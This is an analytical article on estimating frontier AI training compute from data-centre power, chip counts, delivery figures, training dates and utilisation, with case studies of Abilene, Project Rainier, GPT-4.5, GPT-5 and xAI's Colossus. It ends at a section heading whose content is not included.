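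Opening dates also affect the total computing the site could have done. By Epoch AI's dates, Horinger provides about 46,000 megawatt-days of IT capacity between 11 June 2025 and the end of 2026. If Buildings 4 and 5 had each opened immediately after the last image that showed them unfinished, the total would be about a quarter higher. All of the extra capacity would fall between March and August 2026, so it would make a large difference to a run in those months but would not affect one that started in September.

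Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger's three operating buildings have the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's, so this is about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,240 at Abilene on Epoch AI's figures. The 90% confidence interval for the capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, which also reflects uncertainty about which chips are in the racks and how many there are.

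## Counting chips from orders, contracts and announcements

A site's power and cooling limit the number of chips it can run, but the buildings may be half-empty. Orders, company accounts and executives' statements give more direct evidence of how many chips a company has bought or installed. But people count chips in different units, and a chip may start work more than a year after a company orders it.

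### What each kind of evidence establishes

A purchase contract is evidence that a company has committed money, but not that any hardware has arrived. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on Nvidia chips for Abilene, according to Reuters' *Oracle to buy $40 billion of Nvidia chips* (2025). The first racks arrived in June. By Epoch AI's dates, the first building was full four months after the report, and the last two after seventeen months. Oracle may have ordered the chips before the report, so the real lags could be longer.

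Some contracts specify power instead of chips. Amazon announced that Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion on its cloud services over ten years and receive up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. The deal covers several generations of Amazon's Trainium chips, so the number depends on the mix. If the 5 gigawatts are IT power, Epoch AI's figures for Amazon's Indiana campus imply about 3.8 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were Trainium2, or 5.2 million if all were Trainium3.

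A cloud company's accounts show what it spends on equipment, usually for all its sites together, but they can leave out chips that customers pay for. In the quarter to August 2026, Oracle's capital expenditure was $28.45 billion, but customers' prepayments reduced its own outlay to $17.97 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. A quarter earlier, Oracle had said that most of the recent growth in its contract backlog came from large AI contracts in which the customer either prepaid for the GPUs or supplied them. GPUs that a customer supplies may never appear in Oracle's spending. The backlog reached $664 billion in September, according to Oracle (2026), but it is contracted revenue that Oracle has not yet earned and can't be converted into a number of chips.

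Supplier revenue is better evidence of how many chips exist than of who has them. Nvidia reported $11 billion in sales of Blackwell, the chip generation used at Abilene, for the three months to January 2025, as Vladimir_Nesov noted. Suppliers often sell to server makers, who still have to build the chips into racks and ship them. Epoch AI allows three months from the first racks at Abilene to a full building, so chips sold in one quarter probably come into use one or two quarters later. Server makers' statements come closer to the installation date but seldom name the customer or site.

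Executives often give the most recent figures, but they use terms loosely. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told investors in September 2026 that GPU utilisation was 97.9%. He was discussing contract renewals, so he probably meant the share of GPUs that customers were renting. Using 97.9% as the utilisation figure in the hardware formula would more than double the estimate of a run's compute.

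### Dies, chips and superchips

A Blackwell chip is a package containing two compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. A GB200 superchip is a board that joins two of these packages to an ordinary processor, so it has two chips and four dies. An NVL72 system is a rack with 72 chips. Reports use "GPU" or "GB200" for a die, a chip or a superchip, and sometimes for the whole rack.

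Romeo, the LessWrong commenter, at first took "100K GB200 GPUs" to mean 200,000 chips, because each Nvidia GB200 contains two. Nesov replied that only the full phrase "GB200 superchip" clearly refers to the two-chip product. Nvidia itself counted packages as GPUs for Blackwell, but in 2025 it described Rubin, the next generation, by its dies. Nesov recommends checking the chip count against power. Computing speed is less helpful, because companies quote it for different number formats and sometimes with sparsity.

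Abilene had at least three published chip counts by the spring of 2025. In July 2024 Crusoe, the developer, wrote that each building could operate up to 100,000 GPUs. In March 2025 it changed this to "up to 50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s" per building (Crusoe, 2025). According to Data Center Dynamics, Bloomberg reported much lower numbers for the whole site, with 16,000 GB200s by the end of summer 2025 and 64,000 by the end of 2026.

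The trade press added to the confusion. Fierce Network's *Crusoe starts phase 2 of 1.2 GW AI data center build* called Crusoe's 50,000 units superchips, while Converge Digest called them systems.

To choose between these readings, Nesov used two estimates of the power a data centre needs per Blackwell chip, including the chip's share of other equipment. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, had put it at 2.0 kilowatts. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had shown a slide with 85,000 dies in a 100-megawatt data centre, which is 42,500 chips at about 2.3 kilowatts each.

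Crusoe gave the first two buildings "200+ megawatts", or about 100 each. This table shows how much power each chip would have under different readings of the two Crusoe announcements:

| Meaning of the announced number | Chips per building | Power per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 dies | 25,000 | 4.0 kW |
| 50,000 chips, or 100,000 dies | 50,000 | 2.0 kW |
| 50,000 superchips, or 100,000 chips | 100,000 | 1.0 kW |
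| 100,000 superchips | 200,000 | 0.5 kW |
| 50,000 racks | 3.6 million | 0.03 kW |

Of the two figures, only 50,000 chips per building fits the estimates of 2.0 to 2.3 kilowatts per chip. Nesov concluded that Crusoe had counted dies in 2024 and chips in 2025. Crusoe could instead have changed its design between the two announcements, but either way a 100-megawatt building would not have enough power for 100,000 Blackwell chips.

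At 2.0 to 2.3 kilowatts per chip, 50,000 chips need 100 to 115 megawatts. The whole campus would then have 400,000 chips and need 800 to 920 megawatts, well below the 1.2 gigawatts Crusoe had announced.

Bloomberg's numbers were harder to explain. They rise from 16,000 chips to 64,000, which fits a campus growing from two buildings to eight, but 64,000 chips would use only about 150 megawatts. Nesov suggested that someone had counted groups of eight chips, because Nvidia also had an eight-chip GB200 design. Multiplying by eight gives 128,000 chips for the first two buildings and 512,000 for all eight. At 2.0 to 2.3 kilowatts each, 512,000 chips need about 1.0 to 1.2 gigawatts, which seemed to match Crusoe's announcement better. Nesov therefore estimated 100,000 to 128,000 chips for two buildings and 400,000 to 512,000 for the full campus.

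### What Oracle delivered at Abilene

The completed campus fits the low end of Nesov's range. By Epoch AI's figure for the IT power of each building, 64,000 chips per building would have only 1.6 kilowatts each, while 50,000 would have about 2 kilowatts each. The 1.2 gigawatts that made the higher count look plausible is facility power, not IT power.

Bloomberg's figures may have come from an early plan or from a misunderstanding that nobody has identified. According to OODA Loop's *Stargate to Require 64,000 Nvidia GPUs by 2026*, their only source was a person who spoke anonymously about internal plans.

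Epoch AI's total of 1,019,000 H100-equivalents corresponds to about 400,000 chips. This does not independently confirm Nesov's count, because Epoch AI's number of chips at Abilene also comes from Crusoe's announcement, as its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) explains.

Oracle's delivery figures are a better check. Constellation Research reported that Magouyrk told investors on 10 September 2026 that Oracle had delivered 131,000 GPUs at Abilene in its first fiscal quarter, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter. That implies about 69,000 GPUs in the previous quarter and about 200,000 over the two quarters. Four buildings opened in that period, by Epoch AI's dates, so each received 50,000 GPUs on average. The four buildings have 412 megawatts of IT power, or 2.06 kilowatts per GPU, so Oracle must also be counting chips rather than dies or superchips.

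The same figures help to show when the buildings opened. In its April report, Epoch AI counted four buildings as operational. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational, which is only two buildings' worth, and Epoch AI moved the opening of Buildings 3 and 4 to about 23 May. That date may still be too early, because by 31 May, the end of its fiscal year, Oracle had delivered only about 69,000 of the 100,000 chips that the two buildings hold. If deliveries continued at an even pace, Building 4 was not full until late June.

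Deliveries also sped up. Epoch AI's dates imply that the first building received its 50,000 chips at about 17,000 a month. In the summer of 2026, Oracle delivered roughly 40,000 a month. A lag measured at the start of a project can therefore overstate the lag for later buildings.

Company-wide totals are less useful for estimating power per chip. Oracle delivered 850 megawatts and more than 300,000 GPUs across all its sites in the same quarter, which is up to 2.8 kilowatts per GPU. At Abilene's rate, the 131,000 GPUs there account for about 270 megawatts. That leaves 580 megawatts for roughly 170,000 GPUs at other sites, about 3.4 kilowatts each. Some of the 850 megawatts may be facility power, or some of the space may not have chips yet.

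### Project Rainier

Project Rainier is a group of data centres that Amazon equipped with its own Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. The largest is in New Carlisle, Indiana. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *Amazon’s AI Self Sufficiency*, described it as a cluster of 400,000 chips. They counted seven completed buildings with 65 megawatts of IT power each, 455 megawatts in total, and expected nine more buildings in a second phase.

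A Trainium2 chip has two compute dies, like a Blackwell chip, but uses much less power. Patel and colleagues estimated that a rack of 32 chips needs 24 kilowatts in one version of the server and 27 in the other, which has more network equipment. Each chip therefore needs 0.75 to 0.84 kilowatts, including its share of the rack. At that rate, 455 megawatts could run 540,000 to 607,000 chips.

It was unclear whether the announced 400,000 chips were for the seven completed buildings or for all sixteen. Nesov argued that they were probably for the completed seven, which had enough power for about 600,000. The remaining power could have gone to other equipment. Patel and colleagues expected Amazon to share the campus with ordinary servers and a cluster of Blackwell chips, and to install four racks of network and other equipment for every sixteen racks of Trainium2.

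Nesov used a 16-bit speed of 0.65e15 FLOP/s for each Trainium2. At that speed, 400,000 chips perform 2.6e20 FLOP/s, about as much as 250,000 H100s or 100,000 Blackwell chips. Patel and colleagues wrote that the 400,000 Trainium2 chips would have less raw computing power than "a 100k GB200 cluster". The two clusters would be almost equal if they meant 100,000 Blackwell chips, but Rainier would have about half as much computing power if they meant 100,000 superchips.

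Later statements support Nesov's reading. In October 2025 the chief executive of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Epoch AI concluded from satellite images that only the first seven buildings were operating at the time, so those buildings had more chips than the announced 400,000 but fewer than the 600,000 their power might allow.

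Epoch AI gives these seven buildings 398 megawatts of IT power instead of 455. The ratio is 1.14, within the 1.10 to 1.15 that Patel and colleagues estimated for the site's PUE, so Epoch AI may be treating the 65 megawatts per building as facility power. With 398 megawatts, the buildings could run 472,000 to 531,000 Trainium2 chips. That closely fits the reported 500,000 but leaves little power for other servers.

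Amazon says the project took less than a year from announcement to use. It was quick partly because Amazon already had completed buildings when it announced the project. A company that announced a cluster before clearing the land would need much longer.

Amazon also expected Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to be running on more than a million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. The figure is a forecast, and Reuters' *Amazon launches AI infrastructure project, to power Anthropic's Claude model* (2025) reports it as one. But a summary at the top of Amazon's own page and Albergotti's *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (2025) both describe the million chips as already in use.

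A million chips would need about 800 megawatts, at 0.8 kilowatts per chip (calculated from Epoch AI's figures). New Carlisle had 626 megawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 785,000 chips, so the other 215,000 must have been elsewhere. Albergotti reported that Rainier extended across three states, and Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* describes a campus in Mississippi that is probably part of it. That campus had 284 megawatts by July 2026, enough for about 357,000 chips. If at least 60% of that capacity was ready at the end of 2025, the campus could have held the rest. Amazon counted chips for both training and inference in the million, so even if the total is correct, it is not the size of one training cluster.

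Anthropic said Rainier would have more than five times the computing power it had used to train its current models. If Rainier was equal to 250,000 H100s, the earlier system was equal to fewer than 50,000. Amazon repeated "more than five times" in October 2025, when the project had half a million chips. That would raise the upper limit for the earlier system to about 62,000 H100s, but Amazon may have reused the old wording. Amazon still gave Rainier "nearly half a million" chips when it announced the later 5-gigawatt deal, so a count in a new press release may be an old one.

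Trainium2 may no longer be the only chip at New Carlisle. Epoch AI's summary of the site mentions only Trainium2, and its figures for the first sixteen buildings give about 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt. For the two buildings that opened in October 2026, the ratio is about 1,040, almost the same as for future buildings where Epoch AI expects Trainium3. Dividing the site's total power by 0.8 kilowatts per chip would therefore probably give the wrong number of chips for those two buildings.

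### Checking a count against power, price and supply

A chip count should agree with three other quantities:

chips × power per chip ≈ IT power in use by those chips

chips × price per chip ≈ spending on them

chips at all sites ≤ chips that suppliers have shipped

The $40 billion order for Abilene shows how these checks can disagree. SiliconANGLE's *Oracle reported to buy 400,000 Nvidia chips for first Stargate data center* (2025) described it as 400,000 GB200s, each with two Blackwell chips. SiliconANGLE and Reuters both relied on the Financial Times, so they count as one source. This table compares the two possible meanings of the 400,000:

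| | If they are chips | If they are superchips |
|---|---|---|
| Total chips | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| Power needed at 2.0 to 2.3 kW per chip | 800–920 MW | 1,600–1,840 MW |
| Price per chip in a $40 billion order | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Chips in four of the eight buildings | 200,000 | 400,000 |

The completed campus has 824 megawatts of IT power, and Oracle delivered about 200,000 GPUs to four buildings. Both figures are consistent with a total of 400,000 chips, but not 800,000.

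The price suggests the opposite, because $100,000 per chip, before paying for any buildings, looks too expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the whole campus cost $31.2 billion, or $78,000 per chip including the buildings. Nesov estimated $22 billion to $35 billion for a system of 400,000 to 500,000 chips, roughly $55,000 to $70,000 each. Romeo assumed $100,000 in total for a superchip, or $50,000 per chip, which matches the price in the right-hand column.

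The power and delivery figures are stronger evidence here, because both describe what is at the site. The $40 billion could include network equipment or chips for other sites, or the reported amount could be wrong. Buyers of this size rarely disclose their prices or exactly what an order includes, so a price check is mainly useful for catching very large errors.

A general chip shortage probably doesn't explain why Bloomberg's figure for the summer of 2025 was only 16,000 GB200s. Nesov put the cost of a data centre with 16,000 Blackwell chips at about $1 billion, or $62,500 per chip. Even if Nvidia had charged that much for the chips alone, its $11 billion in Blackwell sales by January 2025 would have covered about 176,000 of them, although other customers could have taken most of those.

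Worldwide chip supply is a weak test of the chip count at a single finished site. The 255,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene at the end of 2025 were little more than 1% of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI estimates suppliers had sold worldwide. Supply is a more useful test for a list of planned sites. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the seven American Stargate sites would have enough power for 20 million H100-equivalents when complete, as many as the whole world had at the end of 2025, and most of the chips for those sites did not yet exist. An analyst adding up sites also has to avoid counting a chip more than once when it appears in Nvidia's sales, Oracle's deliveries and OpenAI's announcements.

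Outsiders have fewer ways to check the chip count for Rainier. Amazon designs Trainium chips for its own data centres, so they have no market price, and no supplier reports sales of finished Trainium chips to Amazon the way Nvidia reports Blackwell sales. The count of 500,000 therefore depends mainly on Amazon's statements and power estimates.

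## From a site's capacity to the compute of one training run

The number of chips at a site limits how much training could have happened there. To estimate the compute of one run, an outsider also needs to know what share of those chips the run used, when it began and ended, and its utilisation and number format. Release dates, prices, staff remarks and figures for a company's total capacity help narrow the range of estimates.

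### How much of the site the run used

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was trained on a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, with a 10% chance that the true number is lower and a 10% chance that it is higher. Epoch AI based the range on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and on another analyst's estimate.

However, a training run may use more than one site. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the compute for GPT-4.5 "was not available as part of one cluster" and that OpenAI had to train across several, as quoted on the reference page *GPT-4.5*. An estimator who counts only the chips at the best-known site could therefore underestimate the run's compute.

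The laboratory's total capacity is a safer upper limit. OpenAI has disclosed using 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts these figures into chips by assuming that OpenAI added chip models each year in the same proportions as Nvidia had sold them a few months earlier. This gives 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) a year later. A second calculation, from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, gives 506,000 and 1.64 million.

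These totals rule out some very large runs. A 16-bit run of 1e27 FLOP needs a million H100-months, which would occupy 333,000 H100s for three months. That is 87% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024, when the company also had hundreds of millions of users to serve. In FP8, the run would have needed about 43% of that capacity, which is possible but still a lot.

A laboratory usually uses most of its chips for work other than any one training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3% respectively. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic operations than of the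 money, because chips are idle more often during experiments. Even so, an estimate that assigns all of a company's capacity to one run is almost certainly too high.

### When the run began and ended

A model's training ends no earlier than its data cutoff, the date of the newest material it was trained on, and no later than its release date. Neither date shows when training began, since developers can add recent data late in a run.

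The tracking page *GPT-5* lists the model's data cutoff as September 2024 and its release date as 7 August 2025, so training ended sometime in the roughly ten months between them. The page also gives training dates of January to April 2025, but these appear to be its own estimates, not OpenAI's statements.

Even this wide window may miss most of GPT-5's pretraining. Nesov thinks OpenAI probably pretrained GPT-4o in late 2023 or early 2024 and later built o3 and GPT-5.1 on the same pretrained model. If GPT-5 came from that model too, most of its pretraining finished over a year before its release, and the September 2024 cutoff reflects later training on newer text. Anyone who based an estimate on OpenAI's early 2025 clusters would then have both the hardware and the dates wrong.

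The delay between pretraining and release also varies. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 probably trained from May to September 2024, which leaves about five months before its release. Denain and Wu allow one quarter between a company's spending on a model and the model's release. If a site is still growing, an error of two months in this delay changes the estimated number of chips as well as the number of days.

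### Utilisation, number format and the finished model

The usual 30 to 50% range for utilisation applies to pretraining. Reinforcement learning is less efficient because the model spends much of the time generating text. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning in the main text of their article and 1 to 10% in the appendix. A run with a long reinforcement learning phase can therefore occupy a cluster for months while adding less compute than the cluster's chip count suggests.

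Developers rarely state the number format they train in. Nesov assumes that the largest models now train in FP8, partly because of Nvidia's design choices. Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, runs FP8 4.4 times as fast as BF16, up from twice as fast on earlier chips. Nvidia would have little reason to favour FP8 so strongly if its largest customers trained in BF16. The format of 2024 runs is less certain. OpenAI staff mentioned work on lower precision when they presented GPT-4.5, but Nesov would be surprised if the company had first tried FP8 on its largest run.

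An estimator who knows roughly what a training run cost doesn't need to know the site, the dates or the number of chips. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch AI concluded that training took between 1.1e25 and 1.0e26 FLOP. For example, $30 million at $2 per hour pays for 15 million H100-hours, or about 2.1e25 FLOP in BF16 at 40% utilisation. But "a few tens of millions" could easily mean $20 million or $60 million, and the figure may not include every phase of training.

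Prices are weaker evidence of training compute. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, it charged $75 per million input tokens, 15 times the $5 listed for GPT-4o. The cost of processing input depends mainly on the number of active parameters. If GPT-4.5 had 15 times as many, and OpenAI had increased the training data in proportion, training it would have taken 225 times as much compute. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o is 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have needed at least 2.25e27 FLOP. Even 100,000 H100s running for 165 days in FP8 at 50% utilisation would supply 1.4e27. The price must therefore reflect something besides size, such as a higher profit margin or limited serving capacity.

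The speed at which a model generates text can also put an upper limit on estimates of its size. To generate a token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, which takes longer for a larger model. Nesov calculated that a version of GPT-4.5 with 7.2 trillion total parameters, the size he would expect from a run of 6e26 FLOP, would need five eight-chip servers of Nvidia's B200s and could generate at most 44 tokens per second, even with a technique that predicts several tokens at once. If users saw higher speeds on those servers, the model was probably smaller. It could still have taken as much compute, because a developer can train a small model on more data.

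The last kind of evidence is a model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that would explain another model's scores. It used this method to estimate 3.6e25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The method works best among models trained in similar ways, so it would have been poorly suited to GPT-5.

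### Starting from the whole company

Nesov's 2026 estimate takes the opposite approach. It begins with a company's total capacity, without identifying a site, and assigns part of it to pretraining. He puts the leading AI companies at 1 to 2 gigawatts each in late 2025 and assumes that the largest pretraining run used 300 megawatts. That is enough for about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which have nearly the same total speed. Three months of training then gives:

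200,000 chips × 2e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.9 million seconds ≈ 1.3e27 FLOP

He considers this a reasonable figure for the largest models of 2026 and thinks Anthropic's Mythos 5 is probably one of them. Neither the 300 megawatts nor the three months comes from a company's statement. The table shows how the result changes if one assumption is wrong and the others hold.

| Assumption | Nesov's value | Alternative | Result with the alternative |
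|---|---|---|---|
| Power used for the run | 300 MW | 200 MW | 8.4e26 FLOP |
| Type of chip | H100 or Trainium2 | Blackwell | 1.7e27 to 2.2e27 |
| Chips working, on average | All of them | Two-thirds | 8.4e26 |
| Length | 3 months | 5 months | 2.1e27 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30% | 9.5e26 |
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 | 6.3e26 |

The total capacity is the best-supported part. OpenAI puts its own capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and, in a memo to investors, put Anthropic's at 1.4. Epoch AI treats the Anthropic figure cautiously because it is OpenAI's estimate of a competitor and because Anthropic reportedly spent only about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. On these figures, 300 megawatts would be 16% of OpenAI's capacity or 21% of Anthropic's.

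Spending provides a rough check on that share. At $2 per GPU-hour, running 200,000 H100s for three months costs about $880 million. This is about a tenth of the $9 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research and training compute in 2025, close to the share that Denain and Wu found for 2024. However, their share covers all of OpenAI's final runs that year, so a single run of this size would leave almost no money for other final runs.

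The method is weak because companies don't always use the compute they have for their main product. Nesov's figure for early 2024 has the same problem, although it is based on a particular site. He estimates that 32,000 H100s in one building at Goodyear would supply 2e26 FLOP in three months. He thinks this hardware probably trained GPT-4o, but also that the model is much smaller than the best size for that much compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP, so Nesov's figure is four times the top of that range.

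A model also has to be large enough to use the compute. Nesov estimates that 1.3e27 FLOP suits a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters, trained on 160 trillion tokens. A commenter disputes his model sizes and thinks the GPT-5 models have only about 100 billion active parameters. At that size, using 1.3e27 FLOP would require about 2,200 trillion tokens, eleven times the unique data Nesov assumes is available.

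A company-wide estimate includes both runs spread over several sites, like GPT-4.5, and sites that nobody has found. But it can't detect staging, because it assumes the number of chips is fixed throughout the run.

### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. If each new flagship model had received the same share of that capacity, GPT-5 would have used far more than GPT-4.5.

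A change in training methods explains this. Until about September 2024, developers typically used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reinforcement learning techniques then made additional post-training far more useful. Epoch AI estimates, from limited data, that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training matches an older model that needed $200 million of pretraining.

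OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5. But post-training a larger model takes more time and experiments, and competitors were ahead in some areas. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's much smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

Outside OpenAI, too, the best model was often not the one with the most training compute. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times its training compute. The compute used in the largest runs was growing fivefold a year, which would be an increase of about 56 times over the same period.

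Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, including experiments, than to develop GPT-4.5, even though the final training run used less. It bases this on OpenAI's spending on research and training compute, which rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. An outsider watching only construction and power would have seen continuous growth. Epoch AI has found that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

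Epoch AI expected the change to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up much of the total, after which further growth would require larger runs. Its prediction that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5 agrees with OpenAI's later statement that Astra was its largest run.

### Testing for a staged run

Suppose the four-block cluster from earlier belongs to a company that releases a model soon after month 9. There are at least four explanations for how it pretrained the model:

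- It staged the run, starting on the first block and adding the others as they opened. The run gets 24 block-months by month 9.
- It waited for all four blocks and started at month 6. The run gets 12.
- It used an older cluster somewhere else, and the new blocks contributed nothing to pretraining.
- It gave the first two blocks to other work, such as serving users, and started pretraining on the last two at month 6. The run gets 6.

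If the run was staged, assuming four blocks for all nine months (36 block-months) overestimates its compute by 50%, and assuming that the company waited underestimates it by half. Knowing which explanation is correct can therefore matter more than knowing the utilisation.

The table compares what an outsider might observe with what each explanation would lead one to expect.

| Observation | Staged | Waited | Older cluster | First blocks on other work |
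|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block busy from month 0 | Expected | Possible | Possible | Expected |
| An executive says at month 3 that the site is "training" | Expected | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| No fast link between blocks until month 6 | Very unlikely | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Developer discloses compute equal to 20 block-months | Possible | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
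| Developer reports that chips were added during pretraining | Expected | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely |

The easiest observations to make are the least useful. A busy first block fits every explanation, since a company that waits for the rest of the cluster will probably use the block for something else. If an analyst thinks a busy block is 95% likely with staging and 80% likely without it, seeing one raises the odds of staging by less than a fifth. An executive's remark about "training" is similarly weak evidence unless it specifies pretraining.

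Disclosed parameter and token counts are much stronger evidence because they give the total compute directly. But they can rule out a late start only when the total is more than a late-starting run could have used. A total of 12 block-months is consistent with a run that began in month 6, a staged run that stopped at month 6, or a run on an older cluster. A report of the chip count at each stage, like Meta's for Llama 3.1-405B, would show that a run expanded. Linking the expansion to new construction would still require a site name or dates, because a run can also expand on a finished cluster, as when the Apertus team doubled its chips on a supercomputer that was already complete.

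Detailed power records could help if anyone published them. Engineers have to stop a run before adding a block, so power in all the older blocks should drop together, then return at the same time as the new block's load appears. Serving users would not normally produce this pattern, but a network failure or a planned restart could. One such drop would therefore be suggestive, and a drop each time a new block opened would be fairly convincing.

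At Abilene, OpenAI's statements and Epoch AI's opening dates narrow the possibilities. Aidan Clark's remark about pretraining at the Texas site makes it very unlikely that OpenAI pretrained Astra only on an older cluster. OpenAI released the model about two months before the last two buildings opened, so it did not wait for the whole campus.

The run may have expanded after it started, and how far it could have expanded depends on when pretraining ended. If OpenAI needed as long between pretraining and release as it apparently did for GPT-4.5, pretraining ended around early April 2026, when only two buildings were open, so the run could have grown from one building to two at most. If the gap was three months, pretraining ended in early June, shortly after the next two buildings opened. Jensen Huang's figure of a little over 100,000 GPUs also suggests that the run stayed within about two buildings.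 Oracle had delivered roughly 300,000 GPUs to the site by the end of August.

The two remaining explanations give moderately different compute estimates. If the run started when the second building opened on 24 December and ended on 3 April, it would have had 200 building-days, or about 8.4e26 FLOP in BF16 at 40% utilisation. Starting when the first building opened on 26 September would add 89 building-days and raise the total to about 1.2e27 FLOP. Both figures assume that the run used every chip in the open buildings, and FP8 would double them. Public evidence does not show which start date is closer to the truth.

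### Combining the ranges

GPT-4.5 is a convenient case for combining these uncertainties because Epoch AI has published ranges for the number of chips used in its training run and the run's length. Multiplying the lowest value of every factor gives 6e25 FLOP, and multiplying the highest gives 1.4e27 FLOP. That range is too wide to be useful, since the factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme.

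A simulation avoids this problem by drawing a random value for each factor, multiplying the values and repeating this many times. Denain and Wu used 50,000 draws for their cost estimates. Within each draw, they used the same utilisation and rental price for every model, because an error in either would probably affect all the models in the same direction.

For a single run with simple ranges, the distribution that such a simulation would approach can be calculated directly. The calculation here treats the ranges for chips, length and utilisation as lognormal, so a value twice the middle estimate is as likely as half of it. Each range is taken to cover the middle 80% of possibilities. BF16 and FP8 are given equal chances, and there is a 50% chance that the run was staged and used two-thirds of its final chips on average, as in the four-block example. These last two probabilities are assumptions,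 and nothing public indicates that OpenAI staged GPT-4.5.

| Factor | Range | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Number of H100s | 40,000 to 100,000 | 33% |
| Number format | BF16 or FP8 | 31% |
| Length | 90 to 165 days | 15% |
| Average share of the final chips | Two-thirds or all | 11% |
| Utilisation | 30 to 50% | 10% |

The middle estimate is 2.9e26 FLOP, and the 90% interval runs from 1.1e26 to 8.2e26, a factor of about 2.8 in either direction. Without the allowance for staging, the middle estimate would be 3.6e26.

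The true figure could fall outside the interval if the input ranges are wrong, for example because Epoch AI has misidentified the cluster or because the other sites that Tootoonchian mentioned contributed many more chips than Epoch AI assumes. The calculation also treats the factors as independent, though OpenAI may have planned a shorter run because it had more chips, and FP8 may have lowered utilisation. Accounting for either effect would narrow the interval.

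The number of chips is the largest source of error, followed closely by the number format. If OpenAI disclosed either one, the 90% interval would shrink from a factor of 2.8 to about 2.3 in each direction. Disclosing the exact utilisation would reduce it only to 2.6.

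## A worked estimate: Grok 3, Grok 4 and the Colossus cluster

Colossus, xAI's first site in Memphis, opened in two halves of about 100,000 chips each. xAI has said how long each half took to build and roughly when it finished pretraining its Grok 3 model, which is more than most developers disclose. An outsider can use this information to estimate the run's compute to within about a factor of two, for a given number format, but it is harder to tell whether the run ever used the second half.

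### When each half started working

Elon Musk announced the first half of the cluster on 2 September 2024. He wrote that xAI had brought 100,000 H100s online that weekend, 122 days after starting, and would double the total to 200,000 chips within a few months. *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes the post. Counting back 122 days puts the start of work in early May.

The cluster may have been "online" without all 100,000 chips running. That July the existing substation could supply only 8 megawatts, far too little for so many H100s. Buntz (2025) reports in *Musk's xAI launches Grok 3*, an article for the trade magazine R&D World, that xAI added temporary generators. If xAI had power for only 30,000 chips during the first six weeks of a three-month run, the run would have had 195,000 chip-months instead of 300,000, and it would have been staged even within the first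 half of the cluster. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

The second half of the cluster is harder to date. xAI's web page *Our gigafactory of compute* gives 92 days for the doubling and puts "full scale" in February 2025, 276 days after groundbreaking. If the 122 days also started at groundbreaking, the 276 days ended around 3 February, and xAI began the second half in early November, two months after opening the first. If xAI instead began the second half as soon as the first opened, it would have finished around 3 December. Epoch AI uses 18 February as the opening date in its list of AI supercomputers, following confirmation the day before, but mentions some evidence that the second half was working by 4 December. Grok 3's pretraining ended between the December and February dates, so the new chips could have contributed to it only if the earlier date is right.

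The number of chips is also slightly uncertain. The xAI page lists 200,000 H100s in one place and 180,000 in another, while Musk posted that 50,000 of the chips would be H200s. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same peak speed, so Epoch AI counts the finished cluster as 200,000 H100-equivalents. Hetzner describes the H200 as roughly twice as powerful and seems to take Musk's post to mean that adding 50,000 of them would double the cluster's capacity. On that reading, the hardware formula would give only 150,000 H100-equivalents, but xAI later referred to 200,000 actual GPUs.

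### Three cases for Grok 3

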